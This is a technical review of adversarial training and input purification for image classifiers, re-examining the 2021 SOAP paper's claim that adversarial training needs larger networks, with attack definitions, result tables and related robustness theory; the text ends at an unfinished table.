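# Adversarial training and input purification on small and large neural networks

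## The two defences and how they are measured

Adversarial training and input purification are two ways of defending an image classifier against adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. In adversarial training, developers attack the training images and train the classifier to label the attacked versions correctly. Purification leaves the classifier largely unchanged and adds a purifier, a procedure meant to remove the attack from each image before it reaches the classifier. Researchers had tried both by 2014. In *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*, Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021) reported that purification outperformed adversarial training on a small network, and they attributed this to the network's size.

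### Adversarial examples and budgets

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. When Goodfellow and his colleagues added a pattern too faint to see, GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The pattern moved each pixel value by 0.007, up or down, in whichever direction raised the classifier's loss. The loss is the number that training reduces, and it grows as the network gives the correct label less probability.

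Changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. Suppose a classifier's score for some class is a weighted sum of n pixel values. An attacker who raises each value with a positive weight by ε, and lowers each value with a negative weight by ε, increases the score by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. This increase grows with n even if ε stays fixed. For a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values and ε = 8/255, it is about 96m. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way.

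An attacker with no limits could simply swap the panda for a real gibbon, so experimenters fix a perturbation budget, ε, and state the norm in which they measure it. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the two usual norms are these:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. A budget of ε in this norm lets the attacker move every pixel value, each by at most ε.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker can spread this budget thinly or spend it in one place.

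Most of the experiments use two sets of small images. MNIST consists of greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels. (CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand.) *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and these have become the usual values. The MNIST budget can be much larger because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or paper, so a digit stays legible under changes that would ruin a photograph. At a budget of 0.5 or more, however, the attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can tell the images apart.

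There is less agreement on ℓ2 budgets, and published tests on CIFAR-10 have used both 0.5 and 2. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, so it fits within an ℓ2 budget of 2. But that ℓ2 budget also lets the attacker change just four pixel values from 0 to 1, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget.

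The threat model specifies the attacker's budget and what the attacker knows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the network's architecture and training algorithm, and query the network. Most tests of these defences also give the attacker the trained weights, which makes the attack "white-box". Having the weights helps the attacker less than it might seem, because an attacker without them can often train a substitute network, create adversarial examples against it, and use them on the original network.

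### What each defence computes, and when

Write f_θ for a classifier with parameters θ, L for the loss, y for the correct label of an image x, and δ for the perturbation. Mądry and colleagues express adversarial training as a single problem:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

For the inner maximum, the attacker finds the perturbation within the budget that most increases the loss on a given image. For the outer minimum, the trainer finds parameters that minimise the average (E) of this worst-case loss over the images. In practice training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, the trainer runs an attack on the current network, computes the gradient of the loss on the attacked images and updates the parameters. Danskin's theorem implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case δ gives a descent direction for the whole min-max problem. Real networks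 are not smooth everywhere, as the theorem assumes, and real attacks only approximate the maximum, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

Adversarial training adds computation only during training. The CIFAR-10 attack took seven gradient steps per image, each needing about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training took roughly eight times the usual computation. The MNIST attack took forty steps. Once trained, the classifier runs as fast as any other network of its size.

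Purification replaces f(x) with

f(π(x))

where π is the purifier. Ideally π would turn an attacked image back into the clean one. It cannot do so reliably, as Shi and colleagues point out, because several different clean images can lead to the same attacked image, and at test time nobody supplies the right label or the attacker's budget. A purifier therefore needs some other guide to what clean images look like. It also runs on every input, attacked or not, and may damage images that had nothing wrong with them.

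Input purification adds computation mostly at inference, when the classifier is in use. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, timed seven purifiers and found that a classifier with a purifier in front took between 4 and 518 times as long per image as the classifier alone. Many purifiers also need their own training, which adds computation once, before use.

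### The attacks

The panda's attackers used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one gradient step and spends the whole budget on it:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f_θ(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

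xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f_θ(xₜ), y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. The attack increases the loss, despite the "descent" in its name. It usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and an attacker can restart it several times and keep the best result.

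Two other attacks try to find the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduces CW, which minimises ‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ), where g is zero or below exactly when the classifier gives the label that the attacker wants. A binary search finds a good value for the constant c. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) approximates the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest decision boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. Either attack may return a perturbation larger than the budget ε, and a test at a fixed ε must then count the attack as failed or shrink the perturbation to fit.

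Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) to avoid tests that depended on how well PGD had been tuned. It combines four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and use different losses; FAB, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation; and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. By 2022 the public leaderboard RobustBench listed AutoAttack scores for more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark.

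### Why a weak attack flatters a defence

Two accuracies describe a defended classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images it labels correctly with the defence on. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls for reporting clean accuracy alongside any robustness claim. This is good advice because a defence can raise one accuracy by lowering the other.

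Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because an attack can miss an adversarial example that exists within the budget, and the image then counts as correctly classified. A weak attack gives a loose bound. Mądry and colleagues tested the same adversarially trained MNIST network with different attacks. It scored 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under forty-step PGD, and 89.3% under PGD with a hundred steps and twenty restarts. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

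Sometimes PGD itself is the weak attack. Croce and Hein describe a CIFAR-10 model whose outputs were so large that the computer rounded nearly every entry of the gradient to zero. PGD had no direction to follow, so the model looked robust. Dividing the outputs by a constant restored the gradient without changing the model's decisions, and PGD then gave a much more accurate estimate. When they ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, robust accuracy was lower than published for all but two, and by more than ten percentage points for thirteen.

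Another possible error in testing a purifier is to use a purifier-blind attack, in which the experimenter computes δ against the static classifier f and then feeds x + δ to the whole defence. The purifier changes the image after the attacker has finished, so a perturbation tuned to f may fail simply because the purifier has altered it. An adaptive attack targets f(π(x)) to find perturbations that survive purification. For an adversarially trained classifier the two attacks are the same, because the classifier is the entire defence. Running identical PGD code on both defences can therefore produce a comparison that looks fair but tests adversarial training at full strength and purification only weakly.

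An adaptive attack can still be a poor one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their designers had already tested with some adaptive attack. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack built for it. AutoAttack is not a substitute for these tailored attacks. Croce and colleagues note that it was meant for static classifiers, and that optimisation at test time can stop its attacks from working properly.

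### Capacity and the size of a network

Capacity is how complex a function a network can represent. People can't measure it directly, so they count parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Parameters are easiest to count in a fully connected network (FCN), where every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Each connection has its own weight, and each unit after the input layer adds a constant called a bias. In a network with 4 inputs, 3 hidden units and 2 outputs, the first layer has 4 × 3 = 12 weights and 3 biases, or 15 parameters. The second has 3 × 2 = 6 weights and 2 biases, or 8 parameters, which brings the total to 23.

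A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across the image and reuses the same weights at every position. A layer of 32 filters, each 3 by 3 pixels, on a greyscale image has 32 × 9 weights and 32 biases, or 320 parameters, however large the image. On an MNIST digit, with the edges padded, this layer produces 32 × 784 = 25,088 outputs. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs could compute the same function but would need about 19.7 million parameters.

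Residual networks are CNNs with shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to the block's output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Wide residual networks have more filters per layer. WRN-28-10, for example, is 28 layers deep and ten times the base width. A 3-by-3 convolutional layer with *a* input channels and *b* output channels has 9*ab* weights, so making a network ten times wider gives most of its layers about a hundred times the parameters.

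The parameter count is a reasonable guide to capacity within one family of networks, but a bad one across families. Swapping an FCN for a CNN changes both the number of parameters and how the network uses them, and either could account for a difference in the results. A network may also fail to learn a function that it can represent. Goodfellow and colleagues recall the theorem that a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any function as closely as one likes, and add that it does not guarantee that training will find the desired function.

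The 2021 comparison leaves open whether the better defence depends on the size of the classifier and, if so, why. Knowing the parameter count alone is not enough to answer either question.

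## The 2021 experiment that compared both defences on small and large networks

Shi and colleagues presented their purifier, SOAP (Self-supervised Online Adversarial Purification), at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations. They compared it with adversarial training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using a smaller and a larger network for each dataset. They make their claim about network size in one sentence of the MNIST discussion. They never vary size while holding everything else fixed, but their tables contain enough figures to check the claim.

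### How SOAP purifies an image

SOAP gets its purifier from the classifier itself, whereas many purifiers are separate models placed in front of the classifier. Most of the network is an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation. Two smaller parts, called heads, take this representation as input. One head outputs the class, and the other does a self-supervised task, such as working out which way up a photograph is, where the right answers come from the image instead of human labels.

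Shi and colleagues train the encoder and both heads together by minimising

L(f_θ(x), y) + λ · L_aux(x)

where L is the classification loss, L_aux is the loss on the self-supervised task, and λ sets how much the second loss counts (100 on MNIST, and 0.5 or 1 on CIFAR-10, depending on the task). They add random noise to the training images but never attack them, which saves time. On small networks, a pass through the training images took about as long as it does in adversarial training with FGSM. On large networks it took longer than that, but in both cases it was much faster than adversarial training with PGD.

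When an image arrives for classification, the defender can't lower L, because computing L requires the correct label. L_aux requires no label. Both heads use the same representation, so an attack that distorts it enough to change the class should also raise L_aux. The hope is that altering the image to bring L_aux back down will restore the right class as well. SOAP does this with a version of PGD's update that runs downhill:

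xₜ₊₁ = Π′( xₜ − γ · sign(∇ₓ L_aux(xₜ)) )

PGD adds each step to raise the classification loss, while SOAP subtracts each step to lower the self-supervised loss. PGD's projection keeps the image within ε of the clean original. SOAP has no access to the original, so its projection, Π′, keeps the image within a purification budget, ε_pfy, of the input image. SOAP takes five steps, each of size γ = 0.1 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10. Shi and colleagues found that a few large steps worked better than many small ones, which could get stuck close to the attacked image. Large steps leave some noise behind, but the classifier can handle it because its training included noisy images.

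The best ε_pfy depends on the attacker's budget, which the defender doesn't know. If ε_pfy is too small, the purifier can't undo the attack. As ε_pfy increases, the average self-supervised loss L_aux of the purified images falls, then levels off once ε_pfy is slightly above the attacker's true budget. SOAP therefore purifies each image with a range of values and keeps the smallest ε_pfy that minimises L_aux.

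SOAP takes a lot of computation. According to Croce and colleagues, the version they tested used eleven values of ε_pfy, with five steps for each value and two copies of the image at each step, which makes 110 forward and backward passes before the final classification. They found that it took 518 times as long to run as the classifier alone, although its designers had called the extra computation "practically negligible per sample".

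Shi and colleagues used three self-supervised tasks:

- **Data reconstruction**, for MNIST. The second head is a decoder that redraws the digit from its representation, and L_aux is the squared distance between the original digit and the redrawn one. SOAP doesn't classify the redrawn digit. It uses only the gradient of this loss, to alter the input.
- **Rotation prediction**, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The network receives four copies of the image, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the second head predicts how far each has turned. Training uses the ordinary classification loss for this. Purification uses squared error instead, because the ordinary loss led SOAP to choose too small an ε_pfy.
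- **Label consistency**, also for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The network receives two versions of the image, and L_aux is the squared distance between the two sets of class scores. The classification head does both jobs, so this task adds no parameters. At test time one version is the image itself and the other is a flipped and cropped copy.

Rotation prediction fails on digits because 0, 1 and 8 look the same upside down and a 6 becomes a 9, while reconstruction is difficult for photographs. SOAP's MNIST and CIFAR results therefore come from different purifiers as well as different datasets.

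### The MNIST results and the explanation

The smaller MNIST network was an FCN with two hidden layers, and the larger one was a CNN. Besides adversarial training with FGSM and PGD, the comparison included Defense-GAN, an earlier purifier that relies on a separately trained image generator. The FGSM and PGD attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and the CW and DeepFool attacks had an ℓ2 budget of 4. The attacks on SOAP did not take its purification step into account. The table gives the percentage of test digits that each defence classified correctly.

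| Network and defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD | CW | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, no defence | 98.10 | 16.87 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 1.40 |
| FCN, FGSM training | 79.76 | 80.57 | 2.95 | 6.22 | 17.24 |
| FCN, PGD training | 76.82 | 60.70 | 57.07 | 31.68 | 13.82 |
| FCN, SOAP | 97.56 | 66.85 | 61.88 | 86.81 | 87.02 |
| FCN, Defense-GAN | 95.84 | 79.30 | 84.10 | 95.07 | 95.29 |
| CNN, no defence | 99.15 | 1.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
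| CNN, FGSM training | 98.78 | 99.50 | 33.70 | 0.02 | 6.16 |
| CNN, PGD training | 98.97 | 96.38 | 93.22 | 90.31 | 75.55 |
| CNN, SOAP | 98.94 | 87.78 | 84.92 | 74.61 | 81.27 |
| CNN, Defense-GAN | 95.92 | 90.30 | 91.93 | 95.82 | 95.68 |

On the FCN, SOAP beat PGD training in every column. On the CNN, PGD training led by eight points under the PGD attack and by almost sixteen under CW, with nearly the same clean accuracy as SOAP. Shi and colleagues explain the FCN result by saying that "adversarial training typically requires a large parameter set to learn a complex decision boundary", whereas SOAP does not have this constraint.

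The PGD results are weak evidence for this, because SOAP leads by only 4.8 points and the attack did not take the purifier into account. Adversarial training kept a larger share of its clean accuracy under PGD, 74% against SOAP's 63%. Most of SOAP's advantage on the FCN comes from its 21-point lead on clean digits and its leads of 55 and 73 points under the two ℓ2 attacks.

Shi and colleagues also say that SOAP has great advantages over both kinds of adversarial training on the FCN under all attacks. This is wrong for the FGSM attack, under which FGSM training scored 80.57% and SOAP 66.85%. The mistake matters little in judging SOAP, because FGSM training is a poor defence here and scored only 2.95% under PGD. The FGSM-trained network even scored slightly higher on digits attacked with FGSM than on clean ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the same pattern in larger networks to label leaking,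 in which the classifier learns to recognise the digit from the perturbation that FGSM adds.

The results give less support to the second half of the explanation, that SOAP does not need a large network. SOAP's PGD accuracy was 23 points higher on the CNN than on the FCN, though adversarial training gained more, 36 points. SOAP's gain is to be expected, since its purifier follows gradients from the network's own encoder. Even with the best ε_pfy for each digit, which Shi and colleagues picked using correct labels that no real defender would have, SOAP's PGD accuracy on the FCN reached only 64.76%.

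Defense-GAN is a better example of a purifier that doesn't depend much on the classifier. Its PGD accuracy was 84.10% with the FCN and 91.93% with the CNN, and its clean accuracy hardly changed. But Defense-GAN adds a generator, so a small classifier doesn't make the whole defence small. The same is true to a lesser degree of SOAP on MNIST, where purification needs the decoder as well as the encoder. The paper's list of network layers omits the decoder.

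Shi and colleagues also ran a black-box test on MNIST. The attacker trained a substitute network, starting from 150 test digits labelled by the defended network, then used FGSM on the substitute to create images for attacking the defended network. With an FCN as both target and substitute, SOAP scored 90.35% and PGD training scored 62.87%. With a CNN as the target and an FCN as the substitute, PGD training scored slightly higher than SOAP, 97.79% to 96.02%.

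Purification accounts for only part of SOAP's black-box result on the FCN. With the purifier switched off, the network scored 78.52%, against 25.45% for an undefended FCN. Its training, which combined reconstruction with heavy random noise, therefore contributed 53 points, and the purifier added another 12. An adversarially trained FCN might also have gained from that noise, but the paper includes no test of this combination.

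### The two CIFAR networks

The CIFAR experiments make for a fairer test of size than the MNIST ones, since both networks are residual CNNs. Shi and colleagues call the smaller one "ResNet-18", a name that usually means a network with 64 to 512 channels and about 11 million parameters. Theirs is far smaller. According to the appendix by Shi and colleagues, its layers have only 16, 32 or 64 channels. The main weights can be counted by hand, with nine for every pair of input and output channels in a 3-by-3 layer:

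| Part of the small network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Opening layer, from 3 colour channels to 16 | 432 |
| Four layers with 16 output channels | 9,216 |
| Four layers with 32 output channels | 32,256 |
| Four layers with 64 output channels | 129,024 |
| Final layer, from 64 averaged channels to 10 classes | 650 |
| Total | 171,578 |

Normalisation and shortcuts add at most a few thousand more, so the network has roughly 0.17 million parameters.

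The larger network is WRN-28-10, which has about 36.5 million parameters according to *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks* (2019). The 2021 paper's appendix lists only two blocks in the network's last and widest group, where the standard design has four, which would give about 21.7 million parameters. This is probably a misprint, since the text names the standard network. The large network has over two hundred times as many parameters as the small one if it is the standard design, and well over a hundred times as many if the appendix is correct, mostly because it is wider.

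The PGD attack took twenty steps on both CIFAR datasets, and its ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 was 8/255. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then PGD accuracy, in per cent.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, small | CIFAR-10, large | CIFAR-100, small | CIFAR-100, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.54 / 0.00 | 95.13 / 0.00 | 65.56 / 0.01 | 78.16 / 0.06 |
| PGD training | 74.23 / 42.11 | 85.92 / 41.50 | 42.15 / 20.04 | 62.71 / 21.34 |
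| SOAP, rotation prediction | 71.97 / 38.53 | 90.94 / 51.90 | 35.21 / 11.73 | 60.80 / 22.00 |
| SOAP, label consistency | 84.07 / 51.42 | 91.89 / 53.58 | 52.91 / 27.55 | 61.01 / 37.53 |

With adversarial training, the large network's PGD accuracy was 0.6 points lower than the small network's on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 points higher on CIFAR-100. If a shortage of parameters had limited accuracy under attack, the large network should have done much better.

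SOAP's results are also evidence against the explanation. With label consistency, SOAP beat PGD training under PGD attack on both networks, and its lead grew from 9.3 points on the small network to 12.1 on the large one for CIFAR-10, and from 7.5 to 16.2 for CIFAR-100. With rotation prediction, it lost to PGD training on the small network, by 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.3 on CIFAR-100, but won on the large one, by 10.4 and 0.7. In all four CIFAR comparisons, SOAP did better relative to PGD training on the larger network, the opposite of the MNIST result.

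Rotation prediction was a particularly poor choice for the small network, where SOAP had lower clean accuracy and lower PGD accuracy than PGD training on both datasets. Shi and colleagues write that this version beat *PixelDefend* (2017), an earlier purifier built on a generative model, under every attack except FGSM. But in their CIFAR-10 results for the small network, it was ahead only under PGD, with 38.53% against 29.89%, and PixelDefend led by about eight points under both CW and DeepFool.

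The clean accuracy results are the best support for the capacity explanation. On CIFAR-10, PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 16 points on the small network and 9 on the large one. The drop was 23 points on the small network and 15 on the large one for CIFAR-100, and 21 points on the FCN and almost nothing on the CNN for MNIST. A small network may be able to learn some robustness only by losing accuracy on ordinary images. This claim is narrower than the paper's, but the results on all three datasets are consistent with it.

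### A weak baseline on the large network

Adversarial training's failure to improve on WRN-28-10 may be due more to how Shi and colleagues trained the network than to the limits of the method. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with the same ℓ∞ budget and a very similar schedule. Both teams started with a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by ten after 100 and 150 passes through the training images. Rice and colleagues got 48.6% accuracy under PGD at the end of training, seven points more than Shi and colleagues, with about the same clean accuracy.

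They also found that robust accuracy on test images peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then declined, even as the network kept improving on attacked training images. They call this robust overfitting. At its peak, the network scored 56.8%, higher than SOAP's 53.58% with label consistency on the large network.

Rice and colleagues used ten attack steps per image in both training and testing, while Shi and colleagues used seven in training and twenty in testing. The ten-step test attack was still slightly stronger than another team's twenty-step version. These differences make the exact gap uncertain, but a PGD accuracy of 41.50% is low for this network. As Rice and colleagues widened the network, the best robust accuracy reached during training continued to rise.

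FGSM training failed differently on the large network. Its PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 37.40% on the small network to 0.01% on the large one, while its accuracy under FGSM rose to 91.63%. Rice and colleagues describe a similar failure, called catastrophic overfitting, in which a network fits a weak attack so closely that it fails against a stronger one. They avoided it on CIFAR-10 by starting FGSM from a random point and taking a slightly smaller step. The extra parameters did not protect against a badly chosen training attack, and on this dataset they may have made it easier for the network to overfit to that attack.

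### What the attacks on SOAP measured

Shi and colleagues call their main tests white-box, but the attacks on SOAP did not account for the purifier. They acknowledge that these attacks "only rely on the classification objectives". The accuracies measured under these attacks are therefore very loose upper bounds on SOAP's robust accuracy.

The tables show a sign of this. An attack that takes many steps should lower accuracy more than one that takes a single step, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises researchers to suspect the attack when it doesn't. In six of SOAP's eight results on the two CIFAR datasets, which cover two networks and two self-supervised tasks, accuracy was lower under single-step FGSM than under multi-step PGD. Against the undefended small network on CIFAR-10, by contrast, FGSM left 15.42% of images correctly classified and PGD left none. PGD's more finely tuned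 perturbations seem to have survived purification less well than FGSM's.

CW and DeepFool are even easier tests for SOAP. They look for the smallest perturbation that works, so they tend to stop just across the decision boundary, where a small change from the purifier can move the image back. An attacker who knew the image would be altered would push it further past the boundary. For transfer attacks, the same checklist recommends starting with adversarial examples that are misclassified with high confidence. On CIFAR-10, CW reduced the accuracy of SOAP's small label-consistency network to 0.00% with the purifier off, and switching the purifier on brought it back to 73.95%.

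An odd result with DeepFool supports this reading. Before purification, DeepFool found a perturbation within the ℓ2 budget of 2 for 99.85% of images on the small label-consistency network, but for only 28.22% on the large one. The attack therefore used larger perturbations on the large network, where SOAP's accuracy was 60.56%, against 74.79% on the small one. Shi and colleagues also attribute SOAP's lower accuracy on the harder-to-fool network to these larger perturbations.

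The adversarially trained networks had been trained only against ℓ∞ attacks before they were tested on these ℓ2 ones. Under CW, the small CIFAR-10 network scored 3.14% and the large one 2.06%. The ℓ2 budget was also about four times the 128/255 that Rice and colleagues used in their ℓ2 tests. When they trained a network against ℓ2 attacks at that smaller budget, it classified 68.9% of attacked images correctly at the end of training. The CW scores show that robustness to ℓ∞ attacks didn't carry over to ℓ2 attacks with a large budget on either network. They have little bearing on whether adversarial training needs more parameters.

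The ℓ2 figures for MNIST also appear inconsistent. The appendix gives CW a 100% success rate against the CNN with PGD training, yet the main results give that network 90.31% accuracy under CW. Both figures can't be right if success means a wrong label within the budget. The appendix defines success only as a perturbation with an ℓ2 length below 4, so the 100% may include small perturbations that never changed the label.

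Shi and colleagues tried attacks that took the self-supervised loss into account and reported that these had no advantage. But when Croce and colleagues attacked the whole defence on the small CIFAR-10 network, SOAP's robust accuracy fell to 3.7%.

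## Why a robust decision boundary can need a larger network

Shi and colleagues did not derive their claim that adversarial training needs many parameters to learn a complex decision boundary. The idea goes back to Mądry and colleagues, who supported it with a drawing and experiments on networks of different sizes. Theorists have since proved several versions of it for idealised data, and some have proved results that count against it.

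### Separating boxes instead of points

A decision boundary is the surface where a classifier's label changes. An ordinary classifier only has to put each image on the correct side, but a robust one must also do this for every image the attacker can turn it into. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, those images fill a box around the original with sides of length 2ε. Mądry and colleagues drew a set of points that a straight line separates, but that line cuts through the boxes around them.

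Three points are enough to show this. Class A has one point at (0, 0.5), class B has points at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and ε is 0.4. The line x₂ = 0.25 separates the points. Their boxes are:

| Point | Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A (0, 0.5) | −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| B (−1, 0) | −1.4 to −0.6 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| B (1, 0) | 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.4 to 0.4 |

No straight line separates A's box from the other two. If both B boxes are on one side of a line, then so is every segment that joins them. The segment from (−1, 0.4) to (1, 0.4) passes through (0, 0.4), which is inside A's box.

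The function g(x) = 0.5 − |x₁| separates A's box from both B boxes. It is at least 0.1 in A's box, where |x₁| is at most 0.4, and at most −0.1 in the B boxes, where |x₁| is at least 0.6. A network can compute g with two hidden ReLU units, because |x₁| = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁), where ReLU(t) is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. With only one hidden unit, the boundary would still be a straight line. The network with two hidden units has 9 parameters, compared with 3 for a linear classifier with two inputs.

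Whether robustness requires a larger network depends on the perturbation budget ε. If ε is below 0.25, the line x₂ = 0.25 separates the boxes as well as the points, so the network doesn't need to be larger. If ε is 0.5 or more, the boxes of the two classes meet and no classifier can be robust. The boundary has to bend only when ε is at least 0.25 but less than 0.5.

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, study this dependence for ReLU networks in general. They divide the budget by half the distance between the two closest points of different classes and call this ratio ρ, which is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 in the example. They prove that for ℓ∞ budgets with ρ above 1/2, some sets of N points with d input values each need a first hidden layer at least min(N − 1, d) units wide. This minimum is two units in the example and 784 for a dataset with as many images and pixels as MNIST.

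Most of the results use the ℓ2 norm. When ρ is small enough, fitting the points robustly takes no more parameters than fitting them at all, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof of this covers only ρ up to 1/(5N√d), which is about one ten-millionth for a dataset of MNIST's size. Above that, there is a gap between the upper and lower bounds. As ρ grows, the first layer must be at least ρ² · min(N − 1, d) units wide for some datasets. The lower bounds are for the hardest dataset of a given size, and real images may be much easier to fit.

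### Tasks with no simple robust classifier

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, lists three possible reasons why robust classifiers are hard to obtain. They might need more training data, take more computation to find, or have to be more complex. Nakkiran then constructs two tasks for which robust classifiers provably have to be more complex.

In the easier task, the label y is +1 or −1, and each input value equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. A linear classifier can predict y by adding up the values and taking the sign. With 100,000 values, the sum averages 2,000 in the direction of y and has a standard deviation of about 316, so mistakes are extremely rare. But an attacker who can change each value by 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier fails on at least a fixed share of attacked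 inputs, however many values each input has. Rounding each value to +1 or −1 before adding undoes the attack completely. MNIST is somewhat similar, because rounding its ink and paper pixels would undo a change of 0.3.

Using fewer of the input values can make a linear classifier less vulnerable, but it then makes more mistakes on clean inputs. Nakkiran proves a trade-off of this kind for linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1. A similar trade-off may have affected the small networks in the 2021 experiment.

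In the harder task, the input is a string of bits, z, plus one extra value equal to ε · g(z). The label is g(z), where g is a yes-or-no function that takes exponential time to compute. An ordinary classifier can read the extra value and always be right. An attacker with budget ε can erase that value, so a robust classifier has to compute g from the bits. Robustness therefore takes exponentially more computation than accuracy does. Nakkiran accepts that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests using one that is merely too hard for networks of a certain size. The construction proves that a large gap is possible, but doesn't provide an estimate of the gap for photographs.

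Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, use data somewhat closer to images. Each input is a mixture of a few patterns from a large dictionary, plus noise, and the label depends on which patterns are present and with what sign. A linear classifier can be very accurate on this data, but they prove that no linear classifier or low-degree polynomial can have meaningful robust accuracy, whatever the training method. The same is true of the network's neural tangent kernel (NTK), a simplified model that keeps the network's random initial features and learns only how to combine them. A two-layer ReLU network does achieve near-perfect robust accuracy when it is trained adversarially.

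One explanation is that simple models can't set weak signals to zero. A clean input contains a few patterns, but an attacker can add small amounts of a great many. These small additions add up in a linear model, whereas a ReLU unit with a suitable threshold sets them to zero.

Under the theorem, size alone doesn't make a network robust. With ordinary training, the same two-layer network has almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training makes it robust by removing a small, vulnerable part of each unit's weights. Allen-Zhu and Li call this "feature purification", which is unrelated to input purification. Complexity in their theorem also doesn't mean parameter count, because the kernel model that fails comes from the same network.

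### Parameters and smoothness

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) gives a bound that does involve the number of parameters. The paper measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant, L. Moving the input by an ℓ2 distance r changes the output by at most L · r. If a classifier outputs +1 for one class and −1 for the other, an attacker has to move an image by at least 1/L to bring its output to zero, so a smaller L makes the classifier more robust.

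Suppose there are n training examples with d input values each, and the model has p parameters. Bubeck and Sellke prove that, with high probability, every such model that fits the training labels more closely than the noise level has

L ≥ C · √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors. C depends on the amount of label noise and on how far below the noise level the model fits. Merely fitting n examples takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd.

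The proof starts with one fixed function whose Lipschitz constant is L. When the input dimension d is high, a smooth function has almost the same output on nearly all inputs, so it can't often be near both +1 and −1. The probability that it fits n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters behaves roughly like e^p functions, so the probability that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). This probability is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

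The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that smooth functions of them stay close to their average value. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property.
- The labels contain some noise. Otherwise a small family might include a smooth classifier that is always right.
- The parameters have limited size, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.

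MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, where robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and was still rising at about 3 million. These are the values of √(nd/p) for those two sizes, first with d as the number of pixels and then with d = 15, the low end of the range that Bubeck and Sellke consider for MNIST's effective dimension:

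| Parameters | d = 784 | d = 15 |
|---|---|---|
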